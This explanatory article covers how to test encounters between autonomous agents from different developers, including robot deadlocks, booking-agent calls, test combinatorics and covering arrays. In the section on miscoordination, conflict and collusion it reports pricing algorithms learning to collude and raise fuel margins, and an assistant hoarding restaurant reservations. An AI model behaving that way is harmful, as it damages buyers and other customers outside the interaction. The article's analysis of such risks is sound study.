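# Testing how autonomous AI agents from different developers interact

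## Why agents that work alone can fail together

An AI agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Companies now use such agents in places that other companies' agents also use, such as pavements, telephone lines, online calendars and markets. Interaction testing examines what happens when these agents meet. Companies usually test an AI product by giving one agent a set of tasks and counting how often it succeeds, but the result of an interaction test depends on at least two agents, and the tester may control only one.

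The software agents that companies deploy usually consist of a large language model (a program trained on text that takes instructions and produces more text) running in a loop. In each pass, the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Reid and colleagues note that self-driving cars and delivery robots have such loops too. The loop matters to a tester because an agent's output is a chain of actions, each depending on how the world responded to the one before. When another agent is part of that world, the chain also depends on what the other agent did.

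An agent's developer is the company or group that builds it and can change it. An encounter is an occasion when two or more agents affect each other's results. The shared environment is whatever they affect each other through, such as a strip of pavement, a phone call, or a restaurant's list of free tables. A combination is a set of agents that a tester places together, and a self-pairing is a combination of two copies of the same agent.

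Delivery robots from rival companies, for example, carry meals along the same pavement and have to get past each other, usually with no way to communicate. In another case, a customer's assistant phones a hairdresser to book an appointment, and the hairdresser's booking agent answers and offers times. These two agents can talk freely, but nobody has specified what they should say.

### Robots that blocked each other

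In October 2026 two delivery robots met bumper to bumper on a narrow pavement in Balashikha, a town outside Moscow, and froze. According to vse42.ru, a Russian news site relaying other outlets, the robots' rules require them to recognise an obstacle and back up in turn. There was too little room to manoeuvre, and both robots tried to give way at once. Human operators watch the fleet around the clock and can take over a robot that freezes. The press office of Yandex, the technology company that apparently runs both robots, says they have trained on more than 4,000 years of simulated driving.

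A deadlock is a state in which each agent waits for another and none proceeds. 360.ru's *Роботы-доставщики заблокировали друг другу путь на узкой дорожке* describes how two robots got stuck this way on a narrow path. Each robot recognises the other as an obstacle and stops to avoid a collision. Each then needs a clear path, and neither can manoeuvre past the other alone in the space available. Neither robot is malfunctioning. A robot that stops for a bin can plan a way round it, and a pedestrian it stops for will usually walk on, but stopping can lead to deadlock when the obstacle is another robot following the same rule.

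A toy model makes the problem exact. Suppose two robots meet where only one can pass, and each independently either goes or holds back. The encounter resolves if exactly one of them goes. If the first robot goes with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the chance of resolving it on one attempt is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Two cautious robots, each going one time in ten, resolve 18% of attempts. So do two pushy robots, each going nine times in ten. A cautious robot and a pushy one resolve 82%. How well a value of *p* works therefore depends on the other robot's value. Real robots use cameras and priority rules instead of tossing coins, but their success also depends on which robot they meet. A robot that always yields does perfectly against one that always goes, but never gets past a copy of itself. A developer who tests one robot alone on an empty pavement learns nothing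 about which of these situations it will face.

Other standoffs have been reported. In April 2026 two robots stopped face to face in Hollywood, beside police, firefighters and paramedics attending to a man in distress. Futurism, working from a bystander's video, reported that half a minute passed before one robot backed out. On 6 December 2025 two Waymo robotaxis collided on a residential street in San Francisco and blocked it, trapping a third, according to CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon*.

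The jam in Chicago on 31 August 2026 was bigger and had a different cause. A runner found at least a dozen Coco Robotics robots packed together on North Clark Street. She told CBS News (*Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*) that the ones in the middle seemed to be trying to get out while the ones at the end stood still. Coco blamed a deployment error that rerouted several robots at once as they left their station for the day. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) also reports this explanation. The jam cleared within minutes, and the company said it had added safeguards. If Coco's account is right, the fault was in dispatch, and a developer could have repeatedly tested two of these robots passing each other without finding it.

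Each of these cases seems to involve machines from a single company. This is certain for the Coco and Waymo cases. The Hollywood robots appear to be Serve Robotics', and the Balashikha report implies that Yandex owned both machines.

These standoffs happened even though one company built both robots, could test them together as often as it liked, and could read both logs and repair both sides afterwards. In that respect, the problem was easier to handle than it would be with robots from different developers. But identical robots are unusually likely to mirror each other, and two different makes might break the tie simply by being different. The standoffs therefore show that the failure is real, though not how often it would happen in a mixed pair.

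### The thin record across companies

The best-documented encounter between two companies' machines took place in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve delivery robot. Waymo described the collision in its crash report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). The robot was crossing against a steady red hand signal and stopped in the left-most lane. The car, which had a green light, began its right turn into the right-most lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the car hit it. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the car had braked hard and was moving at 4 miles per hour on impact (*A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024).

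A person may have made the robot's decisive move in the collision, although the sequence resembles a typical interaction failure, in which one machine stops, the other takes the opening, and the first starts again. Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, which was still Serve's practice at intersections. TechCrunch reported no damage, but Waymo's filing lists damage to both machines.

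That is little evidence, and the opportunities for such encounters have grown since. About 100 delivery robots work in Chicago, all from Coco or Serve, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Serve put 50 robots on the city's North and West sides in September 2025, and the Coco jam was on the North Side. The two fleets may pass each other every day without trouble, or they may sometimes get stuck and wait for an operator, in which case the evidence is in the two companies' private logs. Bystanders' videos cannot settle which is true, because people film the robots that stop.

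### Booking agents on both ends of the line

Developers now sell agents for both sides of an appointment call. On the customer's side, Google already makes automated calls in all but five US states to book appointments and ask restaurants about waiting times. In May 2026 it announced calls to collect prices and availability from home-repair, beauty and pet-care businesses, with a US rollout that summer, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported that by September, owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone could try having its assistant, Gemini, call a business for them. Gemini identifies itself as an AI on these calls, and the customer can get a transcript and a recording afterwards, according to 107.5 Kool FM's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Make Awkward Phone Calls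 for You*. On 17 November, Google announced a free rollout of Gemini calling in six countries, including Japan, India and the United States, according to the consultant Rosenberg's *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (2026).

On the business's side, the marketing-software company CallRail sells a voice agent that answers the phone, recognises when a caller wants an appointment, checks the business's calendar in the scheduling service Calendly and makes the booking, according to destinationCRM's *CallRail Integrates Voice Assist with Calendly*. Cisco sells an AI receptionist for its phone system, Webex, and planned to let it schedule appointments from the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *‘Hi, it’s AI speaking’* reports that the software company Base44 launched an agent that both makes and receives calls. In principle, copies of this agent could end up talking to each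 other.

With products like these on sale, some calls very probably have an agent at each end already, but public accounts of such calls are scarce. *Your AI books your dinner*, by the makers of the personal assistant Sutando, describes a call the assistant made to the restaurant chain Haidilao, where another AI answered. One agent offered times, the other accepted or countered, and they settled on a table for three. The makers say neither agent knew the other was an AI. This is a company's undated and unverified story about its own product, and it covers a single call that went well. It makes it plausible that such calls can work but doesn't show how often they fail.

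Failures here would also be harder to notice than a blocked pavement, which passers-by can see and film. Suppose one developer instructs a customer's assistant never to confirm a booking until the business has repeated the details back, and another instructs a salon's booking agent never to repeat the details as final until the caller has confirmed. Either rule is sensible with a human on the other end, because people get impatient and say "yes, fine". But two agents following these rules can keep asking each other to go first until one hangs up. The customer then hears that the salon had no appointment, and the salon records an abandoned call.

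The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists what two assistants from competing developers would have to settle to arrange a lunch: whether they can communicate at all, how one can tell that the other's invitation is not a scam, which restaurant to choose if one user likes Chinese food and the other Italian, and whose credit card pays the deposit. People settle most of this through habit and tact, but developers have to build answers into their assistants, and they have no particular reason to choose the same answers as their rivals.

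### When tests of the parts describe the whole

Engineers routinely infer how a system will behave from tests of its parts. They can test a type of bolt, for example, without building every bridge that might use it. This works only if each part behaves the same in the system as it did in the test, and if someone has specified what passes from one part to the next and how each must respond. A bolt meets both conditions because it is as strong in the bridge as on the test bench, and the drawings state what load it will carry.

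Agents make the first condition harder to meet in several ways. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system being tested, all of which agents weaken. They point out that an agent with a memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change to it. It also selects its own sources and tools while running. And because each step's output becomes the next step's input, variation across a chain of answers can be quite different from what a tester has measured for a single answer.

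Even an agent with no memory and frozen code can break the first condition, because its developer tested it on a sample of situations and another agent can produce situations outside that sample. An assistant that has practised only on human receptionists has met hesitation, background noise and bad moods. It has probably not met a voice that answers instantly and will repeat the same question forty times. The assistant's program has not changed, but the tests never covered how it responds to such a voice.

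The second condition fails because nobody has written the specification for most encounters between different developers' agents. CallRail's agent and Calendly's calendar exchange data in a format the two companies worked out, but the phone call before that exchange is free conversation. Richard and colleagues warn that outputs which are valid for each component can conflict once the components work together. Two robots that each correctly yield to an obstacle are an example.

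Writing the missing specification would deal with the second condition but not the first, since an agent that changes over time may stop following the rule it followed in the test. Developers write such rules for their own fleets; 360.ru mentions priority rules, detour routes and ways out of dead ends. But somebody must have the authority to set the rule. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may deploy into a shared environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet in the open with no central authority. In the last case, failures can come out of interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. Yandex could change both robots in Balashikha if both were its own, but if a Coco robot gets stuck in front of a Serve robot, each company can change only its own robot.

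Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two, and they place the weakness in the argument. Suppose a developer claims that its robot copes with busy pavements and cites ten thousand completed deliveries as evidence. Those deliveries show that the robot got past everything it met, but they don't show that it will get past a rival's robot unless it met rivals' robots along the way. Each new make of robot also adds combinations that no earlier delivery could have covered.

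### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A jam is only one way agents can fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations of making way for an emergency vehicle. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, one on the US rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for a pair without this fine-tuning.

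The experiment is small, and GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date. The two pairs also differ in their training as well as in whether their conventions match, so some of the extra failures could come from the fine-tuning itself. Testing two models fine-tuned for the same country would have separated the effects. But mismatched conventions can cause failures even between capable agents. If one company's delivery robots keep right when they meet something head-on and another's keep left, each company's robots will pass every test against each other. When robots from the two companies meet, both will swerve towards the same side of the pavement.

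Conflict covers agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user is happy, and each restaurant's booking agent has handled a valid reservation. But restaurants hold tables for guests who will not come while other diners go without, and reserving one table would have served the user about as well. A tester who looked at any one of those bookings alone would mark it a success.

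Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Competition between sellers protects buyers, so agents that set prices for competing sellers should not cooperate. They can start to do so without any developer intending it, because an agent that learns from results may learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable. Hammond and colleagues point to German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Investigations found that adoption raised margins over regional wholesale prices by 28% in duopolies. A test of how well two such algorithms cooperate would have scored them highly, because the harm fell on drivers, who took no part in the interaction.

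Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, although split-second situations, such as two vehicles closing on each other in traffic, may leave no time to communicate. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may only pursue more successfully.

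## How the number of tests grows with each new agent

The number of combinations to test depends heavily on whether testers count only pairs of agents or groups of every size. Twenty agents make 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. People who disagree about whether interaction testing is feasible are often counting different things.

### Pairs, triples and larger groups

Suppose *n* developers each have one agent. Each agent can be paired with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents make 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs.

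That count leaves out the *n* self-pairings, one for each agent. They are worth including because the two robots that blocked each other in Balashikha were probably a self-pairing. With them, twenty agents give 190 + 20 = 210 two-agent combinations.

There are *n* ways to pick the first agent in a triple, *n* − 1 ways to pick the second and *n* − 2 ways to pick the third. This counts each triple six times, once for each order, so the number of triples is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6.

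Each of *n* agents is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. One of these is empty and *n* contain a single agent, which leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more.

| Agents on the market | Pairs | Self-pairings | Triples | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 26 | 325 | 26 | 2,600 | 67,108,837 |

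The last row represents a real market. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as many as 26 companies have obtained permits to test automated vehicles on California's public roads.

If each test took ten minutes and the tester ran them one after another, the 325 pairs would take a little over two days and the 2,600 triples about 18 days. Testing all the groups would take nearly 1,300 years.

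Even the last column undercounts, because it includes only groups of different agents. The dozen or more Coco robots that jammed a Chicago pavement were all one company's, so the table leaves them out. Li and colleagues use a stricter standard that covers such cases. They call a set of agents compatible only if every arrangement of its members is acceptable. An arrangement is a sequence of any finite length, and it can repeat agents. By that standard, a single make of robot has infinitely many arrangements (two copies, three copies, and so on), so nobody can test them all. A tester has to stop at some group size and have a reason to think that larger groups will be acceptable too.

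### What the twenty-first agent adds

Suppose a tester has finished all the combinations of twenty agents and another company launches a new agent. This adds 20 pairs to test, one with each existing agent, plus the new agent paired with itself. It also adds 190 triples, one for each pair of existing agents.

Adding a 21st agent to a set of twenty roughly doubles the number of possible groups of two or more, from 1,048,555 to 2,097,130. The new agent can join each existing group, and it can also form a pair with each of the original twenty agents.

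An agent that joins a market early adds far fewer combinations to test than one that joins later. The sixth agent, for example, adds five new pairs and ten new triples. A tester who can easily keep up at first may fall behind later, even if new agents keep arriving at the same rate.

### Assistants on one side, booking agents on the other

Delivery robots form a single pool, in which any robot can meet any other. Appointment calls only pair a customer assistant with a booking agent, so 8 assistants and 12 booking agents make 8 × 12 = 96 pairs. The same 20 agents in a single pool would make 190 pairs. The additional 94 would be 28 pairs of assistants and 66 pairs of booking agents, but two agents of the same kind have no reason to call each other.

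A new assistant adds 12 pairings to this market, and a new booking agent adds 8. The number of tests a new agent needs depends on how many agents are on the other side. A company that launches the fiftieth assistant still has to test it with only 12 booking agents.

The number of pairings grows quickly when several versions of each agent are in use. Customers don't all update their phones on the same day, and a salon may keep last year's booking software for as long as it works. If each agent has three versions in use, the 24 assistant versions and 36 booking agent versions form 864 pairings, nine times as many as with one version of each.

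Leaving out the 94 missing pairs can also miss some interactions. Two assistants that never communicate can still affect each other's results if both want the salon's only free slot on Friday afternoon. Testing every pair of different assistants with each booking agent takes 28 × 12 = 336 triples. An agent that works on both sides, such as Base44's, must also be tested against itself.

### Multiplying by situations

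A tester learns little about a combination from one meeting, because two robots that pass easily on a wide pavement may get stuck on a narrow one. The tester therefore needs to vary the width between the wall and the kerb. Suppose there are four widths, each with and without a kerb ramp and with and without a pedestrian standing nearby. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 situations, so 210 two-robot combinations require 3,360 tests.

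In some situations, the two robots have different roles. If one is coming down a ramp and the other is going up, the tester has to repeat the test with the robots swapped. Each of the 190 pairs then needs two tests, but each of the 20 self-pairings still needs only one, because swapping two copies changes nothing. The total for each such situation is 400 tests instead of 210.

Each pairing also needs testing in the different situations that can arise on a phone call. The time the customer wants may be free, or another customer may cancel during the call and free up a time the booking agent has just refused. With six such situations, 96 pairings require 576 tests, and 864 pairings require 5,184. Each test also needs repeating, because agents can behave differently from one run to the next.

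Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations to test, so the number of tests can grow very steeply even if the tester never puts more than two agents together. Ten conditions, such as rain, darkness and a parked bicycle, make 1,024 situations, and testing 210 combinations of agents in each situation takes 215,040 tests. Richard and colleagues describe the same difficulty within a single agentic system, where exhaustive testing becomes infeasible as the number of relevant factors and interactions grows. An unmanageable number of tests may therefore be due to the number of conditions rather than the number of agents.

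### Is the growth exponential?

Richard and colleagues write that each additional agent "exponentially increases" the number of tests a multi-agent system requires. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* warns of a combinatorial explosion that makes comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

The number of groups grows exponentially, because each new agent roughly doubles it. The number of pairs grows more slowly, with the square of *n*. Doubling the market from 20 agents to 40 raises the number of groups from about a million to about 1.1 trillion, but it raises the number of pairs only from 190 to 780, roughly four times as many. The number of pairs that each new agent adds grows more slowly still, from 20 when it joins 20 others to 40 when it joins 40.

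Experts also confuse quadratic growth with exponential growth. *Feature interaction*, a survey of telephone research by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), says that the information engineers hold about each service grows linearly, while the information about each pair of services grows exponentially. The information about pairs actually grows with the square of the number of services.

Faster computers help much more with testing every pair of agents than with testing every group. If a simulator becomes a thousand times faster, a tester can cover every pair among about 32 times as many agents in the same time, but can add only about ten agents when testing every group.

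The sentence from Richard and colleagues is about assemblies, in which many agents run together as one system. The exponential count is more natural there. If each of twenty agents could be any of three versions, the assembly has 3²⁰ possible configurations, about 3.5 billion, and one more agent triples that. The count is less natural for robots on a pavement, which mostly meet in twos and threes, or for calls, which usually have two parties.

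Whether testing pairs of agents is enough depends on how many failures need three or more agents. Suppose two robots can pass each other on a narrow path because one of them backs into a gateway. If a third robot is following close behind that one, it can't back up, and all three get stuck, even though any two of them would have got through.

In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues define such cases for software features, the optional functions that developers add to a program. An interaction belongs to a set of features only if the set is minimal, meaning that removing any one feature makes the problem disappear. Its order is the number of features minus one, so a problem between two features has order one and the gateway problem would have order two. Testing every pair finds the interactions of order one. To find all the higher-order interactions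 reliably, a tester has to try every combination, so the number of tests again grows exponentially.

But Apel and colleagues think the situation is "not that bad in practice". They expect far fewer interactions to occur than the formula allows, since otherwise software built from features would not work. They also cite a finding by Siegmund and colleagues that features with a higher-order interaction often have lower-order interactions among them too. If the same is true of agents, testing only pairs would often give some warning of problems in groups of three.

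Neither argument automatically applies to agents. Software built from features has been in use for decades, and its survival is evidence that bad combinations are fairly rare. Groups of agents from different developers have no comparable record. Apel and colleagues called for researchers to measure how often interactions of each order occur in real software, and researchers would have to do the same for agents before testers could safely rely on testing pairs alone.

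### What happened with telephone features

Telephone engineers had this problem decades before companies sold AI booking agents. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), features such as call waiting became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. Different people built these features at different times, and each feature changed how the same basic phone call worked. Engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes what another does.

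Calder and colleagues give a simple example of two phone features that conflict. Bob subscribes to call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives and lets him switch to it. He also subscribes to call forwarding when busy, which sends a second call to another number. If Carol rings while Bob is talking to Alice, her call triggers both features. The telephone switch can't both offer the call to Bob and forward it, so he loses one of the services he subscribed to for that call.

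Neither feature's description contains the answer, so someone has to add a rule for the pair, such as having the switch forward the call only if Bob ignores the tone for twenty seconds.

The features can also belong to different people. In another of Calder and colleagues' examples, one subscriber's phone blocks outgoing calls to a certain number. She calls a friend, whose phone forwards the call to that number. Either her blocking or his forwarding must fail, depending on whether the call goes through. This is closer to the case of two AI agents, since each subscriber chose a sensible setting without knowing the other's.

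Zave describes a self-pairing much like two robots on a narrow path. A feature named Call ASAP waits until the subscriber's phone and a chosen colleague's phone are both free, then rings the subscriber and afterwards the colleague. If either step fails, it tries again shortly after. Suppose Alice and Bob each set it to reach the other. When both phones become free, both copies start dialling at about the same moment, so neither can complete both calls. Both give up, wait, and fail again in the same way. Alice and Bob never get to talk, even though both phones are free between attempts.

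Such interactions were common among widely used features. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight of these features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Eight features make 28 pairs, and engineers had needed to work out and specify what should happen in 20 of those pairs, which had 37 interactions in all. Griffeth counts any case where one feature changes how another works as an interaction, so not all of these were faults, and Zave insists that some interactions are useful.

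While the list of features was short, they could do this by hand. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) recommends checking each new feature against the existing ones, one by one. One of the resulting rules is that a caller cannot use automatic callback on a busy line that has call waiting, unless that line already has a call waiting. The number of checks for each new feature grows only in proportion to the number of existing features. But each check took careful thought, and the list grew. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs. Braithwaite and Atlee wrote in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* that developers had implemented thousands of features, and that people could no longer compare all the combinations effectively.

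Researchers turned to software to find the interactions, and held contests to detect them. The Second Feature Interaction Detection Contest encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as the usual two. After a decade of this work, Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing was a tractable solution. They thought researchers understood the problem much better than before. But most published experiments had looked for interactions the researchers already knew about, and few had reached industrial scale. According to Zave, the problem had left developers with runaway complexity, bugs, late and over-budget projects, and unhappy users.

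Griffeth's figure is not a forecast for AI agents, because a telephone feature follows a fixed procedure, whereas a booking agent built on a language model may notice that a conversation is repeating itself and try something else, which may help or make things worse. But telephone engineers had an advantage that testers of agents usually lack. For a long time, one operator controlled the network and could demand to see how each feature worked. Calder and colleagues expected this to end as governments opened the networks to competitors, because rival companies would keep the details of their services private and new services would appear too often for anyone to know about all of them.

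### Who has to test again

A new agent can cause failures in agents that have already passed their tests. Suppose twenty makes of delivery robot all get past each other because each waits a few seconds after stopping and then reverses. A twenty-first make edges forward whenever the robot in front of it stops. An older robot on a path with a wall behind it now gets stuck when it meets the new one. The older robots' developers have changed nothing, and their robots still pass all their earlier tests.

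If each new company pays to test its agent with every existing one, later entrants pay for more tests. The first company pays for none and the twenty-first pays for 20. Established companies never had to pay for that many, so they might welcome the requirement.

But established developers cannot safely leave the testing to the newcomer. The newcomer's engineers will notice when their own robot gets stuck, but they may not notice, or care, that the other robot had to reverse into the road. So each existing developer has a reason to test its own agent with the new one as well. Testing one extra pair takes little work, but each new agent adds another. A company that passed its tests when there were five agents on the market will have 21 more pairs to test by the time there are 26.

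When a pair of agents fails a test, one of the two developers has to change its agent, and the changed agent may then behave differently with all the others. In a market of 21 agents, a change to any agent, new or old, means retesting 20 pairs. If the older agent's developer makes the repair, it pays for the change and the retesting, even though it did not choose the new agent's arrival and could not prevent it.

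Telephone companies often had to make such repairs. Calder and colleagues report that adding a new feature nearly always required changing the original service. An operator that owned both could make the change on its own. Two rival robot companies would have to agree on who makes it, and each can reasonably claim that its own robot worked until the other was introduced.

The number of tests also grows when existing developers update their agents. An agent whose behaviour has changed counts as a new agent, and its old test results may no longer hold. Li and colleagues note that a single over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight, and every other developer's vehicles will meet the new version the next morning.

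## Choosing which combinations to test

When testers can't try every combination, each way of choosing which to test misses different failures. Software engineers have a well-developed method, combinatorial interaction testing, which ensures that every small combination appears in at least one test. Testers can also favour the encounters that matter most, treat similar agents as one, or use early results to decide what to try next.

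### Covering every pair in 25 runs

Suppose four pavements meet at a junction, and a delivery robot arrives along each one. Each robot could be made by any of five companies, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible arrangements.

Pairwise coverage means that every possible pair of makes appears in every pair of positions at least once. There are six pairs of positions (north and east, north and south, and so on), and five makes can fill each in 25 ways, so there are 150 combinations to cover. One run with four robots covers six of them, so the tester needs at least 150/6 = 25 runs. 25 runs are enough only if no run repeats a combination from another.

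A covering array is a table of such runs, with a row for each run and a column for each position. These are the first ten rows of a 25-run array for makes A to E:

| Run | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | E |
| 4 | A | D | D | B |
| 5 | A | E | E | D |
| 6 | B | A | B | B |
| 7 | B | B | C | D |
| 8 | B | C | D | A |
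| 9 | B | D | E | C |
| 10 | B | E | A | E |

In runs 1 to 5, make A arrives from the north and meets each of the five makes once from the east, once from the south and once from the west. Make B does the same in runs 6 to 10. The pairs in the last two columns are AA, BC, CE, DB, ED, BB, CD, DA, EC and AE, and none of them repeats.

A simple rule gives the other 15 rows. The makes are numbered from A = 0 to E = 4, and north and east can be any two numbers, including the same one twice. South is north plus east, and west is north plus twice east, with five subtracted from each sum until it is below five. In run 9, north is 1 and east is 3, so south is 4 (make E) and west is 7 − 5 = 2 (make C). The makes in any two positions determine the other two, so no pair of makes can occupy the same two positions in two different runs.

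*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that covering arrays may repeat some combinations, which makes them much easier to compute for large problems. The number of tests grows roughly as *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors (here, positions), *v* is the number of values each can take (here, makes), and *t* is the size of the combinations to cover. Adding positions therefore requires few extra tests. With five makes, 25 runs can cover every pair of makes at every two positions in a junction of six paths, which has 15,625 possible assignments. But adding a sixth make raises the minimum to at least 36 runs.

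There are four ways to choose three positions and 125 ways to fill them, which makes 500 triples. Each run covers four, so the 25 runs cover only 100 of them. Covering all 500 takes 125 runs, which the tester can generate by taking every combination of north, east and south and adding the three values to find west. Covering every combination of all four positions takes all 625 possible runs.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

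Suppose the robots jam in run 2, with make A in the north, B in the east and south, and C in the west. Any of six pairs could be responsible. Kuhn and colleagues describe ruling out any combination that also appears in a run that passed. But each pair appears in only one of the 25 runs, so this eliminates none of the six. The tester has to send the robots through two at a time, which takes up to six more runs. If all six pass, the jam may need three or four robots.

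A run can also include a pair without testing it. If the north and east robots block each other before the south robot arrives, the tester learns nothing about the south robot and has to repeat the run after fixing the first fault.

### Why phone calls need three-way coverage

The array reduces the number of runs needed at the junction because each run contains several pairs of agents. A phone call contains only one pair, so testing every pairing of eight customer assistants with twelve booking agents takes at least 96 calls. An array can only reduce the number of situations in which the tester tries each pairing.

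Suppose there are ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the requested time is free. These give 1,024 possible situations, so testing all 96 pairings in every situation takes 96 × 1,024 = 98,304 calls. Pairwise coverage takes only 96 calls, one per pairing. The tester varies the conditions across calls so that every agent encounters both the yes and the no case of each condition.

But this tries each pairing in only one situation. Two agents may get stuck asking each other to confirm, but only when the requested time is taken. That failure depends on three factors: the assistant, the booking agent and whether the slot is free. Three-way coverage would find it if it happens every time those three settings occur together. This takes 192 calls, because each pairing can call twice, with all ten conditions reversed the second time. The tester has to choose the settings carefully so that these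 calls also cover the other combinations of three factors.

The standoff in Balashikha was probably also a three-factor failure, since it depended on both robots and the narrow path. Pairwise coverage can easily miss this kind of failure, because the two agents already account for both factors in a pair.

### How many factors do software failures involve?

NIST began studying this question in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared the results with earlier studies. One of these covered 15 years of medical device recalls, though only 109 of 342 recalls had enough detail to use. Another used bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module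 in which researchers planted the errors themselves.

The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
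| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would have caught nearly all the medical device failures but missed 38% of those in network security. No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes covering all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but not guaranteed to find every defect.

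These results may not carry over to agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn in their 2004 paper that the method may work less well for real-time software and other software whose tests depend on sequences of events. An encounter between agents is a sequence of events, and a robot that reverses one second earlier may avoid a jam.

The 2010 guide suggests that failures involve few factors because programs contain few complicated branches. In a sample of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A language model doesn't choose its reply through a readable list of such statements, and anything earlier in the conversation may affect what it writes. If simple branches explain the NIST results, there is little reason to expect the same results from agents that use language models.

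Agents also adapt to each other, whereas a setting such as "Apache on Linux" stays the same throughout a test. *GPTNT* (2026) had language models play a game in which one player defuses a bomb while the other gives expert advice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played with a copy of itself, 22.5% of steps included a message, compared with 34.0% when it played the defuser and a different model advised it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that different models in conversation pull each other away from how they behave with copies of themselves. Makes A and B might therefore get past each other when C is at the junction but not when D is, because A responds differently to D.

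*TestifAI* (2026), which applies these ideas to deep learning, also describes the small number of factors as an assumption and says the effect of larger combinations is challenging to predict. A tester can check the assumption in a small market by running the 125-run array and counting the failures that no pair of robots can reproduce.

### A framework for groups of autonomous agents

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) combines covering arrays with other methods. Its example is a group of satellites that monitors shipping. At each stage, the tester considers what is under test (a component, one satellite or the whole group), what the test should establish and how much each run costs. Components are cheap to test, so the tester can try all or most of their settings. Covering arrays suit the next stage,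 when engineers put components together. Tests of the whole group are the most realistic but the most expensive, so the tester runs only a few and uses each result to choose the next. Testing continues after launch because the satellites keep learning.

Lanus and colleagues also point out that covering arrays can waste runs when some agents are identical. Swapping the orbits of two identical satellites changes nothing, but an ordinary array may include both arrangements. The junction has a similar problem if all four sides are alike, because rotating the arrangement by 90 degrees gives the same test. Only 165 of the 625 assignments are then distinct. If one side has a ramp, all 625 are distinct.

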